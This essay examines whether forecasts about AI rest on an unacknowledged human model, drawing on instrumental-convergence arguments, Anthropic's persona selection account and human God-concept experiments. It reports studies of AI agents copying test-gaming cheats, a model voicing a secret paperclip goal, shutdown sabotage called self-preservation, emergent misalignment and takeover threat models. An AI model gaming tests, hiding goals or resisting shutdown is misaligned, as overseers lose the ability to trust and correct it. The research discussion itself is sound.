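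A forecast can avoid anthropomorphism and still rest on a poor model of AI. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against two fallacies, anthropomorphism and what they call "mechanomorphism", which is thinking of an AI as a mere machine. Their example of mechanomorphism is the forecast that an AI will blindly carry on with its task until humanity dies as a side effect, without ever knowing that people wanted something else. They also think AI is likely to wipe out humanity, but the AI they fear would understand what people want and not care.

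Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who picture a mere machine are often picturing a person with some parts missing. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, told an interviewer that no machine would ever beat him, and said that intelligence included intuition and imagination. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that he expected a computer to play like a human who lacked both. Seven years later Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". The computer found it by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Kasparov was right that the computer lacked human intuition and imagination, but he wrongly assumed that it needed them to play well.

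According to Yudkowsky and Soares, *The Matrix* makes both errors by assuming that machines are coldly logical and that human irrationality therefore disgusts them, although disgust is a human emotion. They recommend reasoning from how an AI is made and how it behaves. They still write that Deep Blue, which had no feelings about chess, behaved as though it "wants to win", using the human word as shorthand for its behaviour.

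### What a determined person might be supplying

The main objection to the shorthand defence is that the argument, even when spelled out, does not establish the forecast of takeover. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis: that certain means, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A forecast of takeover needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

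A forecaster who moves from "power would help it" to "it will take power no matter the consequences" has to assume that the machine is single-minded and has no scruples. Picturing a determined person makes it easy to assume both. Omohundro's sociopath is obsessed with chess and cares about nobody, and a reader who has him in mind may not notice that the argument has yet to establish either point about real machines.

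Omohundro argues that advanced machines would pursue their goals coherently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting fuel, and a clever opponent could exploit the same weakness for money. A machine that can rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies. But Bostrom notes that an agent who doesn't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also doubts that optimization would necessarily weed out every such agent.

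Real systems also get their goals through training, not from a random draw, and Thorstad argues that language models understand moral reasons well enough to make crude mistakes about goals unlikely. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But that was an answer to a direct question, and psychologists learned from theological correctness to distrust people's answers to such questions. Taraz and colleagues found that about three agents in ten made false claims whether or not their instructions included "never lie on Alice's behalf". Those were small lies about who should do which job, far less serious than conquest, but they show that a model able to recognize a falsehood may still tell it.

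Thorstad's bank robbery is also a human example. He has scruples because he is a decent person who cares about many things, and in that passage he gives no separate reason to expect the same of a machine. He is arguing that those who forecast a takeover bear the burden of proof, and for that he only needs an agent with several goals to be possible. A reader who takes more from the example is still modelling the machine on a person, though a nicer one.

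Defenders of instrumental convergence can answer part of the objection without relying on a human model. Tarsney uses random goals to represent the forecaster's ignorance of what an agent will want, without suggesting that engineers choose goals at random. He concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful by default, but that it may not predict much, because one often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The idea is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it most prefers, whatever that is.

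*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It requires only a system whose choices change when someone changes a setting. Its simplest example takes a number from 1 to 6, chooses A if the number is 1, and otherwise chooses B. This system has no goals to pursue coherently, but it chooses B for most settings. The theorem doesn't cover a system that chooses A whatever its setting. For retargetable systems in general, most settings lead to the larger set of outcomes, which usually requires staying on. This result addresses much of the worry about coherence, but "most settings" still counts every setting equally, while developers use training to try to reach particular ones.

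A forecast of takeover needs a premise about training, for example that engineers cannot be confident they have removed a dangerous tendency before they deploy a system. This is a premise about engineering and does not rely on a human model. Tarsney accepts that the argument needs it but is unsure whether it is true. A researcher with good evidence for it can fairly claim that "the AI will want power" is shorthand. If a researcher finds the forecast obvious without ever having considered the premise, some other assumption is probably filling the gap.

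Even a complete and valid argument would not show how anyone came to believe its conclusion. A juror may decide that a defendant is guilty because of his face and later cite the fingerprints. The fingerprints may be good evidence, but citing them does not show what persuaded the juror. Similarly, a researcher may have feared a resentful machine long before reading Omohundro, and surveys suggest that many AI researchers do not know the argument well. Cases where the argument and the human model lead to different predictions are more revealing. If a copy of an AI with the same goal is running safely on another computer, someone who reasons from goals and means should expect the AI to give up its own computer readily. Someone who still expects it to fight for that computer is probably imagining a person who does not want to die.

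## The case that a human model fits AI trained on human text

Bostrom claimed that artificial minds need not resemble ours, but he made an exception for a digital copy of a human brain, which might inherit the original's motives. Nobody has made such a copy. But today's leading AI systems learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and some researchers think this has made them humanlike too, though less so than a copied brain would be. If they are right, forecasters who call AI alien but predict its behavior by imagining a person should stop calling it alien and continue predicting it that way.

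Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the case at length in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on a blog run by Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. They credit the idea to several earlier writers. They also admit that the idea sounds unlikely, since a language model's network is very different from a brain and learns very differently from a child.

### How text could produce a character

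Developers first train a language model to predict how documents continue, a stage they call pre-training. In one story from the post, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has long wanted it himself. A Claude model that had only been through pre-training continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To do this well, it had to keep track of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know. Continuing an argument on a web forum likewise requires imitating the people in it. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters a model learns to imitate in this way.

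In the next stage, post-training, developers show the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it until the Assistant answers as they would like. According to the persona account, this selects and refines a character the model could already play, rather than building a new mind. People who use Claude are dealing mainly with that character, rather than with the model that plays it.

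Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the language model, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as it is sensible to say that David wants the job. A researcher who says that a language model is nothing like us, and then predicts what Claude will do next by asking what a person would do, could be right both times, because the first claim is about the language model and the second is about the Assistant. There would be a real gap between what the researcher professes and how they reason only if they meant the same thing by "AI" in both cases.

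The best evidence for the account comes from odd effects of training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. A human model explains the connection, because someone who secretly plants security holes in a customer's software is probably not a kind person. Training on the same code doesn't have this effect when the requests explicitly ask for insecure code, because giving customers what they asked for is not a sign of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. In another case, training on archaic bird names led a model to write that the United States has 38 states, as a person living in the nineteenth century might.

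One team also looked inside OpenAI's GPT-4o and found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger after training of this kind and largely controlled the resulting misbehaviour. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, so the model seems to have reused something it had learned about villains. Marks and colleagues caution that interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, may find reused patterns more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

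Claude's friendly manner is weaker evidence. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the longer post, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly. Humanlike behaviors that no developer would want are stronger evidence. OpenAI's o3 sometimes said it had run code on its own MacBook. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and seemed to reason worse when it did.

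A persona learned from human text need not resemble a human, because human text also includes stories about machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have rewarded this goal, and think the model took it from stories of AI takeover. Bostrom offered the paperclip-maker as an example of a mind quite unlike ours, and it has since become a stock character for language models to play.

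### What changes if the account is right

Yudkowsky and Soares rejected the argument that AIs will turn on humanity because people made them work without pay. Marks and colleagues think something close to this could happen. If a model portrays the Assistant as someone forced into menial work, it may also portray the Assistant as resentful and have it sabotage its developer. The system doesn't need to feel anything for this to happen, since the model only has to predict what a person in that position would do. Marks and colleagues had not seen Claude Opus 4.6 express resentment towards Anthropic, though it had expressed discomfort with being a commercial product. They recommend that people generally treat the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

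This would prove right the lecturer who predicted that a confined AI would resent its confinement, provided the AI was a descendant of today's assistants. Its keepers might be safer if they treated it courteously and explained their reasons. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in general to come from traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, much the same traits that Pinker accused people of projecting onto machines.

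A human model of AI can be alarming. The post *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* points out that people already have most of the properties that worry researchers about advanced AI: they are competent, pursue goals, deceive one another, and are sometimes very dangerous. Its author calls this view "guardedly anthropomorphic" because people also have inborn mechanisms that make most of them considerate, and these are weak or missing in sociopaths and in every AI system so far. On this view, merely training an AI to behave well, or to understand ethics, probably won't make it safe.

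The post and the persona account both expect AI to resemble people, but they disagree about which people. If a language model learns ambition by imitating ambitious characters, it should be able to learn kindness by imitating kind ones, and human writing contains plenty of both. Anyone who expects AI to learn only the ambition needs to explain why imitated kindness would be less reliable. The post's author argues that human kindness depends on instincts that engineers have not reproduced, but the same could be true of human ambition.

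AI could be hard to manage whether or not the human model fits it. If an AI as capable as a person gets its abilities from the same kinds of thinking that people use, engineers could probably copy it, enlarge it and let its copies share their ideas, so its abilities might grow very quickly. If its abilities come from something unfamiliar, people would struggle to tell what it was trying to do, because they usually understand one another by finding a similar thought in their own minds. The persona account combines the two cases, with a humanlike character running on unfamiliar machinery. People could understand such a system for as long as the character determined what it did.

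### Whether agents behave as people would

A commenter on the post objected that much human wrongdoing comes from peer pressure, and that a language model has no peer group. Since then, developers have put AI agents to work in teams, where they do have peers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used research on human conformity to predict how such agents would behave. People are less inclined to follow a rule when they see others break it with the group's approval. Vaid expected language models to respond to a group's approval much as people do, because they learn from human text and developers train them further to produce work that human judges like.

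Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

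As Vaid had predicted, approval affected copying, which fell from 96 per cent to 68 per cent when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat had been penalized. Vaid had also expected warnings to help least once the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent warned the team, 20 per cent still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled accepted.

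Vaid also discusses a less human explanation. Language models readily reuse solutions they have just seen, and the record contained working code for passing an otherwise impossible test. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too. In another, showing lone agents anonymous cheating code raised the number of cheats from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing the code to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. A message from the cheater recommending the method also had no effect, although a friend's recommendation often sways people.

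Some of the results suggest a social effect. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, while 72 of 84 copied the same code when the record attributed it to their own earlier attempt. Still, someone who thought of the agents as programs that reuse whatever has just worked could have predicted much of what Vaid found. No people took the test, so the experiments can't show whether a human team would have cheated nearly as often.

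The human model also left open which human to imagine. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. People differ in honesty too, but a forecaster who asks what "a person" would do needs to know what sort of person the developer has trained the model to resemble. That may also depend on the setting, since another team found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

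Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested AI agents for diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders to help less often in an emergency when others are present. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both targets with the patients in the test, so the agents had to decide how far to sacrifice one for the other.

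Programs written by teams of agents missed more sepsis patients than programs written by one agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams, while with Sonnet 4.6 the difference was about one point. To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams tended to do these things less. In a statistical analysis that combined the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for those three behaviours. The model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its judgement, although it had to support each finding with a quotation.

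Making one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, and giving the team a written safety specification, brought the teams back to the level of a single agent, a remedy an experienced manager might have guessed. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible.

Obedience could explain part of this without a bystander effect. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and each programmer had one part of the program to write. Srinivasan and colleagues say that keeping to one's assignment can be sensible in itself. Obedience explains less well why the agents did no better when the instructions told all of them to fix any safety problem they saw. However, an agent that never runs the finished program can obey that instruction because it never sees a problem.

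The pattern was weaker on another task, which involved a program that recommends news articles and has to choose between popularity and accuracy. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on this task, at 3 points, and Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap. One could use the human comparison to guess where to look for trouble in a team, but not to predict which model would have it or on which task.

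### Whether training shapes a whole character

If post-training selects a character, what a model learns should carry over to new situations, as it does in a person of settled character. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported some evidence of this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits, much as pupils can memorize an exam without understanding the reasons for a rule.

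Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona post, was less encouraging in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. People also behave better in some settings than in others, but if each lesson applies only where it was taught, the Assistant's good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another, and its character will be a poor basis for predicting what it does.

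A similar doubt applies to the models that turned malicious after training on insecure code, which may not have acquired a consistent character at all. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports a test in which 29 models answered 20 factual questions, each worded three ways and asked 20 times per wording. A judge grouped each model's 60 answers to a question by the position they took. Every leading commercial model kept to a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions. A model trained on insecure code and another trained on examples of cheating did not do so on any question, whereas a villain in a novel would normally have steadier opinions about matters of fact.

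Marks and colleagues offer an explanation for self-contradiction in a different case. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologized and said it was correct. They suggest that the model was trying to play a character with conflicting traits, someone who knows arithmetic but tends to answer "no" to simple questions. They may be right, but that would also mean that training can leave a model with a role no real person could play. In that case, asking what a person would do gives no clear answer.

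An experiment by Gupta and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the persona account. They trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on harmless statements of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and just under 6 per cent of its coherent answers to other questions were then misaligned. Odd taste is not evidence of malice in a person. A defender could reply that the training suggested a contrarian, and that contrarians say shocking things. But if defenders can find a suitable character to explain any result, the account predicts very little. The figure is also uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

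### Errors and concepts that are not human

The inference people make from one ability to another fails for AI. A person who can do research mathematics can presumably count coffee mugs, but an AI that can do the same mathematics may miscount them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, including one that shows a picture of mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to about 86 per cent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

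Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so their results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They do show that a human profile of abilities is a poor guide to an AI's. A superintelligence might outwit every government and still misread a wiring diagram. A forecaster who assumes it would be generally competent, because a brilliant person would be, relies on the human model as much as one who assumes it would get tired.

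Marks and colleagues reply that such errors belong to the author, not the character. A character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the novelist didn't know better. Similarly, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may be trying and failing to portray a knowledgeable assistant. They conclude that the persona account predicts humanlike intentions but not humanlike performance. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute, because a defender can attribute almost any strange behaviour to the model portraying its character badly. It also means the account gives forecasters only part of what they need, since whether an AI could carry out a takeover depends on its performance as well as its intentions.

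A deeper objection is that people may lack the concepts to describe what goes on inside a language model. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model uses in its calculations but that no human concept adequately captures. Lacking a concept is a bigger obstacle than lacking a word. Russian has separate words for lighter and darker blue where English has one, but English speakers can easily learn the difference. Researchers might locate a xeno-representation in the network, switch it on and off, and measure how the model's behaviour changes, yet still be unable to say what it represents.

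Part of Pierucci and colleagues' argument is mathematical. One can list all finite descriptions, first by length and then alphabetically. But if an idealized model has infinitely many possible internal states, no list can contain every property of those states, where a property is any way of dividing them into those that have it and those that don't. So there are more properties than descriptions, and some properties have no finite description. This is true, but the same reasoning applies to the temperature of a bath if temperature can take any value in a range, so it doesn't show that a model has an alien mind. They say that only experiments can determine whether trained models use any of the indescribable properties.

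Their point about method is stronger. Most techniques for looking inside models start with a human concept, such as deception or refusal, and search for something that corresponds to it. Researchers who search this way will find human concepts and may overlook everything else. Marks and colleagues had a similar worry about their own evidence. They do cite studies that found patterns of activity specific to post-trained models, but in one of those studies such patterns made up less than 1 per cent of the total, and many of them concerned familiar matters such as refusing a request.

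A human model could predict an AI well even if the AI's machinery is unfamiliar, because, as Dennett's intentional stance assumes, one can predict a system without knowing how it works inside. The model's predictions could fail in new situations, though. People can often tell how a friend will behave in a situation new to both of them, because they can imagine being in it themselves. If an AI resembles a person only in the situations people have observed, imagining themselves in its place won't help them predict what it will do in others.

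### The dispute over method

Some of the apparent fit between AI and people may come from the observers. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals a system's makers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but when he reviewed videos of Nim's sessions, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. One of Nim's best-known utterances was a 16-sign string of repeated demands for an orange.

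Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar faults in studies of scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and language about mental states that the results do not justify. In one often-repeated anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also point out that many experiments seem alarming because of their cover stories. A model that wavers between completing its task and shutting down seems sinister, but it might waver just as much between two desserts if given conflicting instructions about them.

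Summerfield and colleagues come close to directly charging that AI researchers rely too much on a human model. They note that most of the papers they discuss come from a small, closely connected group who are sincerely worried about powerful AI and may therefore read too much into its behaviour. In support, they cite examples of overstated claims and general knowledge about bias. They did not measure how the researchers think, and most of the claims they criticize concern existing systems.

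They also question whether a language model has a character to discover, since models can play many parts, and an actor who plays a gangster convincingly is not therefore willing to hurt people. Marks and colleagues would agree about the actor but reply that the character is what users meet. And unlike an actor's threats on stage, the messages sent by an AI agent with access to a company's email are real, whichever part it is playing.

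Gupta and colleagues discuss a case in which a human motive turned out to be a doubtful explanation. Some researchers reported that models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism, even when instructed to allow shutdown, and described this as self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) then found that much of the behaviour came from unclear instructions and from the models' incentive to finish their task. An agent that has to complete a set of problems and also accept an interruption may misjudge which instruction takes priority. This counts against fear of death as an explanation, but less clearly against instrumental convergence, since Omohundro's chess robot also stays on to achieve a goal.

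Detectors can mislead researchers in the same way. Gupta and colleagues tested tools that other researchers had trained to recognize deception from a model's internal activity. The tools often flagged deception when the model was openly sarcastic, translating someone else's lie, or playing a medieval peasant who sincerely held false beliefs. They had apparently learned to recognize situations that resemble deception.

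Neither group dismisses the worry about scheming. Summerfield and colleagues say that scheming may well be possible, partly because human writing is full of people who deceive others to gain power, and models could learn to copy them. They thus accept the central premise of the persona account while rejecting much of the evidence for scheming, its most alarming consequence.

Gupta and colleagues also consider the objection that waiting for strong evidence is reckless when the possible harm is catastrophic, since calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They answer that weak evidence can justify monitoring AI systems and reporting incidents, as long as researchers describe it as weak. Another objection is that words like "deception" help researchers see what to look for. Gupta and colleagues accept such words if each study defines them. They also concede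 that some of the traits, such as pursuing goals, may not be especially human, so calling them anthropomorphic may assume too much.

Vaid's experiments avoid several of these faults. Vaid registered the predictions in advance, often changed only one line of the record at a time, and compared permission and imitation as explanations. As a result, the experiments provide less dramatic but more credible support for the human model than an anecdote would.

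### From today's assistants to a superintelligence

The systems in all these experiments are language models, and most had been post-trained to work with people. Even for these systems, Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for everything they do. At one extreme, the language model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only while that suits those aims. Supporters of this view illustrate it with a shoggoth, a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own.

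Between these extremes, a system can deceive people without any of its characters lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to answer most questions as Alice but switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character would be lying, because Bob doesn't know and Alice isn't asked, but the system as a whole would be hiding information it has. Someone who studied only the honesty of each character would miss the deception.

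One experiment gave a hint that a model has preferences even when it isn't writing as the Assistant. The researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for a program to poison a city's water supply, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads", which meant the harmless task, 88 per cent of the time, and with "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave heads and tails about equal chances in tests like this. The preference may belong to the model itself, as the shoggoth view suggests, or the Assistant's preferences may have spread to other roles the model plays.

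Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse the characters a model already has, for roughly the reason that evolution reused the same forelimb bones for many purposes. This is a good argument as long as developers mostly train models to do things a helpful person might do. But other networks learned to play chess and Go better than any human without studying human games, so any pursuit of goals they have did not come from characters in books. A system that learned mainly by trial and error, perhaps by running hundreds of factories at once from sensor readings, might have much less use for a human character than Claude does.

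It is uncertain how far this has already begun. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona account becoming a worse guide, though they describe this as an intuitive impression. Later models are also trained on text about earlier ones, so a recognizable idea of an AI assistant may persist across generations. Marks and colleagues find it plausible that the account will remain as useful as it is now or become much less useful.

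Forecasters who apply the human model to a superintelligence therefore need to say how they expect its makers to train it. If the system is a larger version of today's assistants with modest further training, they have some grounds to expect that it might resent confinement or go along with its peers. Human writing gives them little reason to expect either if the system learns mostly from rewards for results, in settings no one has written about.

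## What experiments on ideas of God found, including one with a supercomputer

Whether researchers use a human model to think about future AI is a separate question from whether that model fits. Psychologists studying whether people rely on a human model they deny using have mostly looked at ideas of God. In the best-known experiments, Barrett and Keil compared what students professed about God with how the same students understood stories about God. In one experiment they replaced God with an imaginary supercomputer, which is about as close as this research has come to the question about AI.

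### Eight stories about God

The students were aged 17 to 28 and belonged to many religions or none. Barrett and Keil asked them to answer as if God existed, using whatever idea of God they had. In the first experiment, 18 students completed a questionnaire about their professed views. Of these, 94 per cent agreed that God knows everything, and the same share agreed that God can read minds and do several mental tasks at once. All 18 thought that God can see things without being near them, and none chose the answer that God is in one place at a time.

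The students also listened to eight stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy is swimming alone in a rocky river when his leg gets caught between two rocks. He thinks he will drown, and he prays. God is "answering another prayer in another part of the world" but before long responds by pushing one of the rocks, and the boy struggles to the bank.

After each story, the students answered a few unrelated questions, such as whether they thought the author was over 30, so that they would remember the gist and forget the exact words. In the story-recall task that followed, they heard a list of statements and had about two seconds after each to decide whether the story had contained that information. Across the eight stories, 44 statements concerned plain facts, such as whether the boy was swimming alone. The other 22 tested whether the students had pictured a humanlike God, with statements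 such as "God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy."

The correct answer to all 22 was no. The river story leaves open whether God finished with the other prayer first or dealt with both at once, and a God of the kind the students professed could easily deal with both at once. Someone who assumes that an agent does one thing at a time will tend to remember reading that God finished with the other prayer first. Such a detail is an intrusion, a human trait that a person adds to an agent although it is in neither the text nor the person's professed view.

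The students judged 86.2 per cent of the factual statements correctly, but only 38.8 per cent of the statements about God. They were not simply guessing, which would have produced about 50 per cent. They cannot have been saying yes to everything either, because the correct answer to about half of the factual statements was also no. Students with a better memory for the facts did hardly any better on the statements about God, which suggests those statements were not just harder tests of memory.

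Because some people remember stories better than others, Barrett and Keil also calculated an adjusted score by dividing each student's accuracy on the God statements by their accuracy on the factual ones. The average score was 0.45, where 1 would mean that a student was equally accurate on both.

While running the experiment, Barrett and Keil noticed that students who filled in the questionnaire before hearing the stories seemed to do better. To test this, they had another 15 students spend ten minutes writing about their beliefs first. One question asked whether God could prevent a flood, work on a crossword puzzle and listen to a thousand people's prayers at the same time. Accuracy on the God statements rose to 47.3 per cent, a reliable improvement but still far below the accuracy on facts. Scores within this group varied widely. One student who wrote a thoughtful answer about whether God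 needs senses got 91 per cent of the God statements right, while another, who wrote only "See above question/answer", got 27 per cent.

### The supercomputer

Another 15 students heard the same stories about a computer called Uncomp, after the experimenter had twice read them a description of it. In the description, set in 4093, the United Nations has built Uncomp to keep the peace and do good. It consists of pairs of microscopic disks, one to sense and one to act, which cover every square centimetre of the Earth. It can read minds by tracking the electrical activity of brains, and can move objects without touching them. It has no central processor, its disks never move, and it can do many different things in many places at once.

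The students then took a seven-question quiz on the description. Fourteen made no mistakes, and the experimenter corrected the other student's only mistake. In the stories that followed, people in trouble called to Uncomp instead of praying, and Uncomp was helping a UN delegate with a crossword, whereas God had been helping an angel.

Although they had just passed the quiz, the students judged only 49.1 per cent of the probing statements correctly, compared with 81.5 per cent of the factual ones. Barrett and Keil left out two probing statements about location because Uncomp's description had already settled where it was. Some students remembered Uncomp moving from place to place, though they had all known minutes earlier that it could not.

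Barrett and Keil suggest several explanations. The description may have been too new and complicated for the students to apply while following a story, so they fell back on an easier, human model. Or the stories may have gradually changed an idea the students had learned only minutes earlier. Either explanation would limit what the result implies about AI researchers, who have usually thought about AI for years. But the result does show that a person can describe a machine correctly and, almost immediately, understand a story about it as if it were something else.

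The adjusted score was 0.60 for Uncomp and 0.45 for God. Barrett and Keil concluded that the wording of the stories could not account for all of the human traits that students gave to God, since almost the same wording had less effect when the stories were about a computer. But the Uncomp students had just heard a list of the computer's powers, while most of the God students had gone straight to the stories. *Anthropomorphism in god concepts* (Peter Westh, 2011) draws attention to a fairer comparison, with the God students who first wrote about their beliefs. They got 47.3 per cent of the God statements right, almost the same as the Uncomp group's 49.1 per cent. Once both groups had been thinking about the agent's powers, students showed little sign of humanizing God more than the computer.

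### With the text in front of them

In a second study, Barrett and Keil divided 81 students into five groups. They gave the students printed copies of the stories and as much time as they wanted, so the students could check each statement against the page instead of relying on memory.

| Who acts in the stories | What the students received first | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Superman | No special preparation | 0.46 |
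| God | An instruction to think of God as "radically different from a human" | 0.56 |
| God | Permission to think of God in any way they wished | 0.62 |
| God | A survey asking how far they agreed that God has certain properties | 0.77 |
| Three invented beings | Written descriptions of the beings' properties, which they could consult throughout | 0.93 |

The invented beings, Mog, Beebo and Swek, came from "another dimension of existence", and their descriptions covered the same properties as the survey about God. Mog, for instance, has no location and can pay attention to any number of things at once. The students who read about these beings scored reliably higher than every other group. Those who had taken the survey scored reliably higher than the Superman group, but the differences among the three lowest scores could be due to chance.

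Telling students that God is radically different from a human did not help, and their average was, if anything, slightly lower than that of students who received no such instruction. The instruction doesn't specify any difference, so a reader can accept it completely and still not notice that finishing one prayer before starting another is a human way of working. Similarly, a researcher could sincerely call superintelligence "alien" and still not know which of their own inferences about it to distrust.

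Having the agent's specific properties in view did help. A student who wondered whether Beebo had stopped one task to begin another could check the description, which said that Beebo can do any number of tasks at the same time. By analogy, a forecaster who has written down that an AI can run many copies of itself should be less likely to predict that somebody could distract it.

However, the invented beings also differed from God in that nobody in the study had grown up with stories about Mog, so there were no old habits of thought to overcome. To separate the two explanations, Barrett and Keil would have needed a group that read stories about God alongside a written description of God. The survey group came closest. Its members agreed on average with 80 per cent of the relevant properties, but those who agreed with more of them did not do reliably better on the stories. Barrett and Keil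 took the survey group's lower score as strong evidence that students were applying their own humanlike idea of God. Westh replies that asking whether God has a property is a weaker reminder than stating that Mog has it.

The Uncomp results somewhat support the view that access to the description matters. The students in that experiment also had no old habits to overcome, and they knew the computer's properties well enough to pass a quiz, but they had to apply them quickly and from memory. Their adjusted score was 0.60, far below 0.93.

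Yes-or-no questions could still have suggested answers to the students, so in a third study Barrett and Keil asked 13 new students to rewrite four of the stories in their own words. In one story, God is listening to two birds beside an airport when a jet lands so loudly that the birds can't hear each other. Several students wrote that God could not hear the birds either. Of the 52 rewritten stories, 26 added human limits of this kind, while only two added anything to show that God lacks such limits. One student turned God into "a homeless man" in one story and "the president of a major corporation" in another, but called God "an unthinkable force" in a third.

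### Whether the stories suggested a human God

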